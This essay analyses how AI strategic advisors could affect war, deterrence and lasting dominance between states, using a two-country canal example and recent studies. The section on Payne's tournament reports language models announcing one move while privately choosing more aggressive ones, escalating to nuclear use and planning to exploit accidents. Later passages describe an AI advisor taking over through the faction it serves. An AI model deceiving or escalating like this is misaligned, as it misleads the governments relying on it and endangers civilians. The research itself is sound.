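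Allies can improve Sudria's odds by adding forces, and they may also bring better information. Britain allied with Japan shortly before the war of 1904 and judged Japanese strength more accurately than other European powers did.

Otherwise Sudria can try to catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The pressure to race is greatest when they are almost level. A leader that will probably win but fears a catastrophe may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for everyone. An AI that only gives advice would presumably carry a much smaller risk, so Norland would have less reason to pause.

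### Sabotage

Sabotage can serve the same purpose as preventive war at a much lower cost. Suppose a cyberattack would cost Sudria $3 billion and reduce the expected rise in Norland's odds from 25 points to 10. The most Sudria could get from later bargaining would rise from $35 billion to $50 billion, so the attack would be worth making unless Norland retaliated too severely.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use similar reasoning in their proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres if those failed. Knowing this, states would be less likely to make such a bid.

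Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already close to this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that data centres are too large and produce too much heat to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have weak security, and that advanced chips depend on fragile supply chains. To make the situation more stable, they want states to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate, and to let rivals verify what they are doing. The clearest trigger would be what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement.

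The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the principle that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim would retaliate. MAIM instead relies on the threat of stopping a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would still slow it down, and that each act of sabotage would show how seriously rivals took the matter. They also doubt that a state would persist against such determined opposition. The first part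 of this reply supports the claim that MAIM would slow a race, but not the stronger claim that it would prevent one.

Another objection is that deterrence requires states to observe each other's progress, which Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) would be harder than the proposal assumes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least encourage states to accept inspections. That is a fair answer in the long run, but states would still face these risks until inspections began.

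Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart, a case Wildeford sets out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks this might happen within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections rivals would have months or years.

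*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the EA Forum, would extend MAIM to several states and combine it with ideas for international control of AI. Countries like Sudria might be safer with partners than threatening sabotage alone.

MAIM applies much less well to a strategic advisor than to a race to superintelligence. Training a new model may require a huge data centre, but a few dozen chips could run an advisor for one cabinet, and Norland could keep copies in several places. Sabotage might delay the next advisor without disabling the current one. An advisor that only gives advice also would not count as an intelligence recursion, so Sudria would have to persuade other states that Norland's access to better foreign-policy advice justified an attack.

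### Reassuring a rival

Norland could instead try to convince Sudria that it would not abuse its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might reassure rivals who fear that it would use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They define restraint as choosing not to make such a threat even after gaining the ability to carry it out.

The main difficulty is that the state with the advisor may gain by breaking its promises. In the canal example, Norland could promise never to claim more than $60 billion, which would leave Sudria with the $40 billion it could expect from fighting now. But once Norland's chance of winning reached 75 per cent, it could demand as much as $85 billion, so breaking the promise would gain it $25 billion. To make the promise credible, Norland could deposit more than $25 billion with a neutral country and forfeit the money if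 it broke its word. In Patell and Guest's formal model of promises backed by penalties, the penalty must similarly be at least as large as the gain from abusing the lead.

A payment that Norland could not recover would be less reassuring than a refundable deposit, because an aggressive government would also be willing to make it if it might prevent an attack until its advisor was ready. But a country made much richer by AI might not miss a deposit that seems large today, and one made much stronger might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in another country. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

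Even if Sudria trusts Norland's present government, its leaders may become more aggressive once they have more power, or a more aggressive government may replace them. Patell and Guest therefore suggest reforms that would outlast a single government, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, they consider weapons that can only respond to an attack, and mechanisms that would lock important military or financial systems if the United States struck first.

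Verification is the weakest part of these plans. Rivals would have to confirm that the AI systems they knew about could not or would not help to dominate them, and that no others existed. Techniques for checking known systems are still new, and a developer can easily remove a model's safety training after an inspection. Checking for hidden systems might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

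Some limits are easier to check than others. A missile that works only inside a permitted area has to detect its location, which is much simpler than working out who started a war. No comparable limit exists for an advisor, because the skills that help it find a fair way to share the tolls would also help it plan a blockade of the canal. The deposit avoids this problem because Sudria could see for itself whether Norland was claiming more than $60 billion, without having to inspect the advisor.

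Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and meant to use it against them. They think it is more feasible in practice because real governments would be unsure about both. The promise might not have to last forever. Norland could take back its deposit once Sudria had an equally good advisor, because the odds would then be even again and Norland would have little to gain by demanding more.

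## Whether advisors on both sides would reduce misperception and war

Once Sudria has an advisor as good as Norland's, each state may judge the other more accurately. That could prevent some wars, because influential scholars trace many wars to false beliefs. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end when fighting has brought them to agree. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), paid more attention to intentions. A frightened state that arms itself can look like one preparing to attack. Its rival then arms too, and each treats the other's response as proof of hostility.

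### How agreement about the odds prevents war

In the dispute over the canal, the prize is worth $100 billion and a war would cost each side $10 billion. Suppose Norland puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, while Sudria puts it at 40 per cent. Norland expects $60 billion from fighting and will not accept less. Sudria expects $50 billion from fighting, so it will concede at most the other $50 billion, and no settlement satisfies both.

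Now suppose that advisors narrow the two estimates to 60 and 50 per cent. Norland will accept $50 billion, and Sudria will concede up to $60 billion, so any figure in between avoids a war. In general, disagreement rules out a deal when:

(Norland's estimate − Sudria's estimate) × value of the prize > total cost of war

Both sides are estimating Norland's chance of winning. The original gap of 30 points is worth $30 billion, more than the $20 billion that a war would cost the two sides together. Any gap under 20 points makes a deal possible, so the advisors need not agree completely or even be right. If both put Norland's chance at 50 per cent when it is really 70, Norland may settle for less than it could have got, but there is no war.

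Advisors could also help by correcting beliefs about the cost of war. A 15-point disagreement would rule out a deal if each state thought a war would cost it only $5 billion, but not if both knew the true costs.

The surveyed officials from NATO allies and partners were so overconfident that governments have plenty of room to improve. An advisor that forecasts as well as the best people should be much less overconfident, and overconfidence on both sides produces the wars Blainey describes.

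### Advisors with different secrets

Two advisors that reason equally well and make no mistakes will still disagree if they have seen different evidence. Suppose the advisors to Norland and Sudria both start by thinking that each state has an even chance of winning a war between them. Norland's advisor then learns of a secret Norlandic missile and raises its estimate of Norland's chance to 70 per cent, while Sudria's learns of a secret Sudrian minefield and lowers its estimate to 40 per cent.

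If the two secrets are independent pieces of evidence, someone who knew both could multiply the odds, 0.7/0.3 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 1.56, which gives Norland a 61 per cent chance. The two states could then agree on anything from about $51 billion to $71 billion. More intelligent advisors would still need the other side's facts to reach the 61 per cent estimate, however well they reasoned about their own files. But if Norland revealed its missile, it would help Sudria defend against it.

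Advisors on both sides might remove disagreements between states if they met the conditions of a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Under the theorem, if two rational people start with the same probabilities and their current estimates of an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have learned different things. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

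The theorem works because an estimate is evidence. If Norland's advisor honestly announced 70 per cent, Sudria's would infer that Norland had good news strong enough to move its estimate from 50 to 70, and would revise its own from 40 to 61. Norland's advisor would reach 61 in the same way after hearing 40, so the two would agree without either mentioning missiles or minefields.

Rivals, however, have a reason to lie. If Norland announced 85 per cent and Sudria believed it, Sudria would revise its estimate to 79 per cent instead of 61, and the most it would concede would rise from $71 billion to $89 billion. Since Sudria knows this, it would also discount an honest announcement of 70 per cent. The two true estimates would never become common knowledge, so the theorem would not apply.

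The assumption that both advisors start from the same beliefs may also fail. One advisor might have learned from archives in which surprise attacks usually succeed, and the other from archives in which they usually fail. They could then share every secret and still disagree. Aumann's conditions describe trusting allies much better than they describe Norland and Sudria.

Advisors may still uncover some secrets without the rival's help, from satellite pictures, budgets or the movements of officials. But Sudria's advisor would also be working out how to hide the minefield, so it is hard to say whether the two governments would know more or less about each other.

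### Wars that accurate forecasts would not prevent

Perfect foresight on both sides would not solve the commitment problem, because a growing Norland still could not bind itself to keep an agreement once it was stronger. Better forecasts could even cause a preventive war by alerting Sudria to a change in the odds that it might otherwise not have noticed until it was too late to fight.

Some prizes are also hard to divide. Suppose Norland and Sudria both claim a holy city that is worth $100 billion to each and that neither will share. Fighting is worth $40 billion to each, so Sudria would rather fight than let Norland have the whole city for nothing. Norland could in principle pay Sudria between $40 billion and $60 billion for the city, or the two could toss a coin, which would be worth $50 billion to each. But voters might never forgive a government that sold a holy city. The coin toss creates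 another commitment problem, because the loser could still expect $40 billion from a war and would therefore have a reason to break its word. An advisor might devise a better settlement, such as joint administration, but it would work only if both publics accepted it.

### Payne's tournament

The argument so far assumes that advisors would judge each other well. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested something close to this assumption in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

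One state had better technology and more nuclear weapons. The other had a much larger army and a leader with a taste for risk. Every turn had three phases:

- **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
- **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next move and gave its confidence.
- **Decision.** It announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could be different.

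Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement (within 50 points) | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
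| Action more aggressive than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action milder than announced | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Forecast of rival within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecast at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Games in which it reached 450 points (tactical nuclear use) | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

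Claude's deceptions were the most systematic. When it chose an action scored below 200 points, it had announced something similar 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, the range that includes the nuclear threats, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record but still failed to adjust. The table slightly overstates deception, because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. In one of Payne's main examples of a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war.

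The models' forecasts were fairly good on average, but some of the worst errors came at decisive moments. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game and won six of eight. Its opponents kept expecting restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. In another, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding a real strike, then predicted only a threat. An advisor with an excellent record in quiet years could mislead a government in the same way if the rival's situation suddenly changed.

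Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic attack in 76 per cent. The first figure may be a little too high, since it counts any action worth 450 points or more, and two of those actions are only threats. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their decisions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

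The rules of the game explain some of this. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Each side also saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so they could not negotiate before acting. Under these conditions, escalating was often good strategy. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and the tested models are now several generations old.

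### Signs of restraint

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), from the CSIS and Scale AI team behind the earlier foreign-policy benchmark, found much more restraint. It gave eight models 76 nuclear-crisis scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. The models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

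GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so newer models alone do not explain the contrast. It arises partly because Payne's games involved many decisions, averaging about 16 turns, or 32 decisions across the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it at least once. That is only half of Payne's figure, and his scoring and deadlines probably account for much of the rest. Still, because the risk accumulates over many decisions, a low rate of nuclear use on single questions is not very reassuring for a long crisis.

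Small changes in the question changed the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 4 to 8 percentage points more often. Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examined whether prompts in Japanese would make models more restrained, and Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. If so, Norland's and Sudria's advisors could give different advice simply because their ministers speak different languages.

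Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, ran six models through four crisis exercises that groups of graduate students had already played, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. They justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, yet every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. Cooperative language in an advisor's memo is therefore a poor guide to how risky its recommendation is.

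### Two advisors built on similar models

Norland and Sudria might both base their advisors on the same open-weight model. The advisors would be likely to share errors, but the damage would depend on the kind of error. If both overrated Norland's army by the same amount, the two states would still agree about the odds and could make a deal. If both assumed that a rival always backs down when firmly threatened, both would recommend a threat, and neither state would back down.

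In one of Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear actions by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. In another, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. These were single games in different scenarios, but they suggest that having the same model on both sides does not by itself guarantee peace or war.

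Models from different companies often give different answers. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement among their six models at 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and at 0.39 when they added the students. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers about escalation.

A shared model could also make each side easier to predict. Norland could run its own copy, brief it as Sudria's cabinet would, and see what it recommended. This might calm Norland if the copy advised Sudria to stay on the defensive, or tempt it to demand more if the copy advised Sudria to give way. But the method would often fail. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to the same model five times, with the options reordered, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear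 and non-nuclear choices. Norland would also have to guess which secrets Sudria had put in the briefing.

### Advice at machine speed

Leaders who consult an advisor once a week have time to notice a misunderstanding. Mazarr's anecdotal experiments ended in spirals of escalation. He imagines a much faster contest, in which each country's AI judges intentions that another country's AI has helped to form, and the systems continuously probe each other for small advantages. More frequent exchanges would create more chances for a crisis. If one exchange in 10,000 set off a crisis, two governments that exchanged moves once a week would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of a crisis in a year. At 24 exchanges a day, the chance would be about 58 per cent. Many of those moves would be trivial and so less dangerous than a weekly diplomatic note, but each would have to be, on average, more than 150 times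 less likely to set off a crisis for the yearly risk to stay the same.

The danger may already have appeared outside experiments. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the technology industry gave too little attention to a real crisis between the two nuclear powers because it was preoccupied with imaginary ones.

A strategic advisor need not work at this speed, because people still make the decisions. Two governments could agree to wait a day before acting on any recommendation that involved military forces. The agreement would be hard to keep in a crisis if either side thought it would win by moving first.

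### What leaders would do with the advice

Payne's models held command, so his tournament cannot show what human leaders would have done with their advice. A president might have rejected a nuclear strike that a model would choose in order to avoid losing a game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models, not about the human judgement that wargames exist to study. They suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

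That criticism is weaker when the question is what an advisor would recommend. If a model has learned too much from public threats, its advice may contain the same bias, and a leader with little time could follow that advice. Payne's results are therefore useful as a warning about the options a leader might be given. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which studies the private reasoning of AI agents in strategic games, similarly does not claim that the agents mirror real states.

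Games that include people come closer to the real situation. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO players faced an AI-run Russian side in an Arctic crisis, and the AI kept up enough pressure to shape their decisions. But the AI was the opponent, not an advisor. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would randomly assign pairs of human teams to play a crisis with advisors on neither side, one side or both, and then count the wars.

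Human leaders may also distort the advice by the way they ask for it. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, an opinion article in TIME, warns that AI may give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Suppose Norland's president believes that Norland has a 70 per cent chance of winning and asks the advisor for the best evidence that Norland would win. Sudria's president, who puts Norland's chance at 40 per cent, asks for the best evidence that Norland would lose. They get equally persuasive lists. The gap between their estimates is still 30 points, which is enough to rule out a deal, but both presidents are now more certain and less likely to listen to a doubtful general.

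This would reverse the hopeful case, because two excellent advisors would entrench the disagreement they were meant to remove. The framing results from the nuclear benchmark give the warning some support, although they came from adding sentences about danger, not from stating a leader's opinion. Staff could reduce the risk by putting the question to the advisor in neutral words, before telling it what the president thought, and by asking it to argue Sudria's case as well. A president who wanted agreement could still keep asking until the advisor agreed.

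### A shared advisor

The two states could instead consult one advisor that both trusted. Adversaries have arranged to share information before. After the 1973 war, the United States flew reconnaissance missions over the Sinai and gave the results to both Egypt and Israel. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange warnings of missile launches, but it never opened.

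A shared AI advisor could read both sides' secret files inside a sealed system, announce only its conclusion, and then erase what it had read, which a human mediator would find difficult. In the canal dispute, it would see the missile and the minefield and announce that Norland's chance was 61 per cent. Sudria would learn that Norland had some hidden strength, but not what it was. Japan could not prove its strength in 1904 without giving away its plan, but an advisor of this kind might have confirmed that strength while keeping the plan secret.

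Each state would still gain by deceiving the advisor. Norland could submit plans for a missile that did not work, and Sudria could leave out the minefield to keep it a surprise. The advisor would therefore be most useful for claims it could check, for example against test data or an inspection. Both states would also have to be sure that neither had tampered with the model or could access the files. Even an honest answer of 61 per cent would not help if the real problem was that Norland would be much stronger next year.

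Explaining accidents would be an easier task for a shared advisor. In Payne's tournament, 86 per cent of games included an accidental escalation. Only the side that suffered the accident knew what had happened, and some models planned to exploit the confusion. If a Norlandic missile battery fired by mistake, a shared advisor with access to the battery's command logs could tell Sudria within minutes that nobody had ordered the launch. Norland would have to grant this access before any crisis began, when it would be hard for either side to predict which of them would make such a mistake.

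## Whether an early lead could become lasting dominance

Advisors on both sides can balance each other only if the weaker state eventually catches up. Some writers on AI think it might never do so, because a state that led at the right moment could turn a small lead into permanent dominance, an outcome often called lock-in. In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a remark that Michael Horowitz quotes in *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power* (2018).

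### What the argument for lock-in relies on

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the argument that an early lead could become lasting dominance. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, the position from which one state could impose its will on all others. In past technology races, the leader was often a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead matters more when the technology is improving faster. With a three-month lead, a state's AI systems would be about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's if capability doubled every year, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

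Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, and attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons and sensors. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be equally decisive.

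In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons. They expect either level to come from new military technology, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure or sensors that reveal every submarine.

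Advice plays a clearer part in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that advises a state on geopolitical strategy as Otto von Bismarck advised the kings of Prussia. He lists it with autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda as tools for seizing power. He expects the advisor to make the other three more effective and probably to devise strategies he has not thought of. But the runaway lead he fears comes from AI that designs the next generation of AI. None of these writers argues that a state could lock in its dominance through advice alone.

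Many experts reject the idea that a state could use AI to lock in its dominance. The "dominance doctrine" is one of three views in the survey by Amadori and colleagues. Under the "extinction doctrine", people lose control of superintelligent AI, so no state wins. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over many jobs and speeds up science, but separate states and the basic structure of the economy survive. The survey does not show which view is most common because it does not count how many experts hold each one. A state could lock in its dominance only if its AI were powerful enough to overturn the balance of power and obedient enough to leave the state in charge.

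In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that a state should bet on both winning the race to superintelligence and turning its lead into lasting dominance. A state that races risks losing to its rival, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. They see little sign so far that China is racing.

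A strategic advisor could cause the third risk without commanding any weapons. In a comment under Grace's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI acting as a "strategic advisor" to one of them. The faction that followed the advice would win the war, and the AI would end up in charge.

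### What advice alone could compound

An AI advisor could help fund its own improvement, because better policy raises growth, growth pays for more computing power, and more computing power makes a better advisor. Suppose Norland's advisor raises its growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, and Norland spends 1 per cent of its $2 trillion output on computing. After a year, its economy is about $20 billion larger than it would have been, which pays for another $200 million of computing. That adds only 1 per cent to the $20 billion Norland was already spending, too little to improve the advice noticeably. Norland could improve its advisor much faster by moving money into computing from the rest of its budget.

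Well-timed moves against rivals could do more to make an early lead last. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, which he calls perhaps the most important single action they can take. An advisor might work out when to impose such a ban, which allies would need to join, and what they would want in return. It could also recommend signing long-term contracts with mineral suppliers and customers before Sudria realised their value.

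Moves like these could lengthen the lead that made them possible. If the advisor cut Norland's fielding time from 12 months to four and a chip ban raised Sudria's model lag from seven months to 14, Norland's effective lead would grow from −1 month to 14 months.

Whether such a lead runs away depends on how much extra lead each month of lead produces. If every month ahead lets Norland make moves that add r more months, an initial lead of L months grows to:

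L / (1 − r)

A seven-month lead becomes 14 months if r is 0.5 and 70 months if r is 0.9, and it never ends if r is 1 or more. In practice r would probably fall over time, because a state makes its best moves first. For example, Norland can cut off Sudria's chip supply only once, and doing so gives Sudria a strong reason to build its own chip factories.

A state can also make long-lasting gains from a short lead that never grows, for example by negotiating a ten-year tariff agreement. A dozen such agreements would be worth having, but they would expire, and Sudria would bargain harder over the next ones.

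### How large and how long a lead would have to be

Small differences in growth rates take a long time to change the balance between states. If one economy grows at 3 per cent a year and another at 2 per cent, the ratio of the first to the second rises by about 10 per cent in ten years and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 71 years. If the first grows at 12 per cent instead, the ratio doubles in about seven years.

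The table applies the same calculation to leads of different lengths. It assumes that the faster growth lasts only as long as the lead.

| | 3% against 2% | 12% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain from a 7-month lead | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Relative gain from a 14-month lead | 1.1% | 12% |
| Relative gain from a 10-year lead | 10% | 155% |
| Time to double the ratio | 71 years | 7 years |
| Time to go from a quarter to half of world output | 113 years | 12 years |

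Good advice might conceivably add one percentage point to growth, which would be a remarkable achievement for any government, but it could hardly add ten. Amodei thinks sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent may be possible, but he expects it to come from faster science, manufacturing and much else. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The right-hand column therefore describes a state that has automated factories and laboratories as well as a very good advisor.

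Growth that accelerates would make an early lead more valuable. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI and robots can build more AI and robots, so that a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches this size after t years:

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If two economies of 60 and 40 units do not trade, and each has an annual growth rate of k times its size, with k set at 0.001, they start by growing at about 6 and 4 per cent. Their sizes are 150 and 67 after ten years, and 600 and 100 after 15 years, so the larger economy goes from 1.5 times the size of the smaller one to six times. This shows how a modest lead could grow, although the model cannot hold for long because the larger economy becomes infinite before the end of year 17.

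Trade changes the result because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. An AI leader might reach that share, since Britain's position in the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output. But the country would also have to stop its technology from spreading, against the wishes of its own companies, and Forethought is unsure whether any government could do that.

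Military lock-in might need less time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If AI made technology advance ten to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. A seven-month lead would then be enough only if progress were at least about 51 times faster. Kokotajlo later wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake, so these figures are only a rough guide.

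Lasting dominance would require far more than an advisory lead has so far looked likely to provide. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and slow adoption by the leader's own government could cancel out that lead. Locking in an advantage through economic growth would take a decade or more, even at 12 per cent a year. Locking it in through weapons might take months, but only if AI were already doing most of the research, in which case the advisor would be a minor part of the leader's advantage.

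### Nuclear deterrence

A state that feared domination could threaten nuclear retaliation. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that this threat would remain effective despite advanced AI, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and even one that got through could do intolerable damage.

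Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome nuclear deterrence, with sensors that locate submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that remains. But stopping every warhead is very hard. If a rival has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one independently, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one gets through. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them.

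A strategic advisor might help a state avoid provoking a nuclear response, though advice alone could not intercept a missile. Amodei worries that a state could use surveillance and propaganda to take over another without there ever being a clear moment when retaliation would make sense. An advisor could plan a similar series of small gains, such as a port lease, a favourable debt settlement or a friendly candidate's election. No government would start a nuclear war over a port, so nuclear weapons would protect a rival's survival much better than its influence.

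### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project. The weapon was plainly more powerful than anything its rivals had, but the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in June 1948. An airlift had supplied the city for almost a year when the blockade ended in May 1949.

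Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States could use a lead in superintelligence to offer China a deal on safety and non-proliferation. The United States made a comparable offer in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it.

American leaders might have achieved more with the bomb if they had threatened or attacked the Soviet Union before it could build its own, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed. Commenters on Grace's post disagreed about whether this would have worked. One thought a few bombs followed by many more could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived far greater losses in 1941 and 1942. The sceptic has a good case, because a lead in technology takes time to become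 a lead in numbers, and the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948.

Later evidence suggests that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for extracting concessions. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in about 20 per cent of cases and other states in about 32 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such threats lack credibility because carrying them out would harm the attacker too much for too little gain. Nuclear states may still get some concessions without making threats, which the data would miss. However, Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between two nuclear-armed states, the one with the larger arsenal won more often.

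This evidence is stronger against lock-in through weapons than against gains from advice. Norland can benefit from knowing Sudria's lowest acceptable tariff without threatening Sudria. But a state that wanted permanent control over others would need to make them obey against their will, and four years of nuclear monopoly did not give the United States that power.

### Winning wars and getting results

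The Gulf War is a weaker precedent for dominance than Aschenbrenner suggests. The coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground fighting, but Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years. The United States removed him in 2003 but failed to create the kind of government it wanted in either Iraq or Afghanistan. Weisiger points out that it did not fail for lack of military strength. He expects AI-written propaganda to make the problem worse, because people who suspect that a foreign AI wrote a message may resist the occupier more stubbornly.

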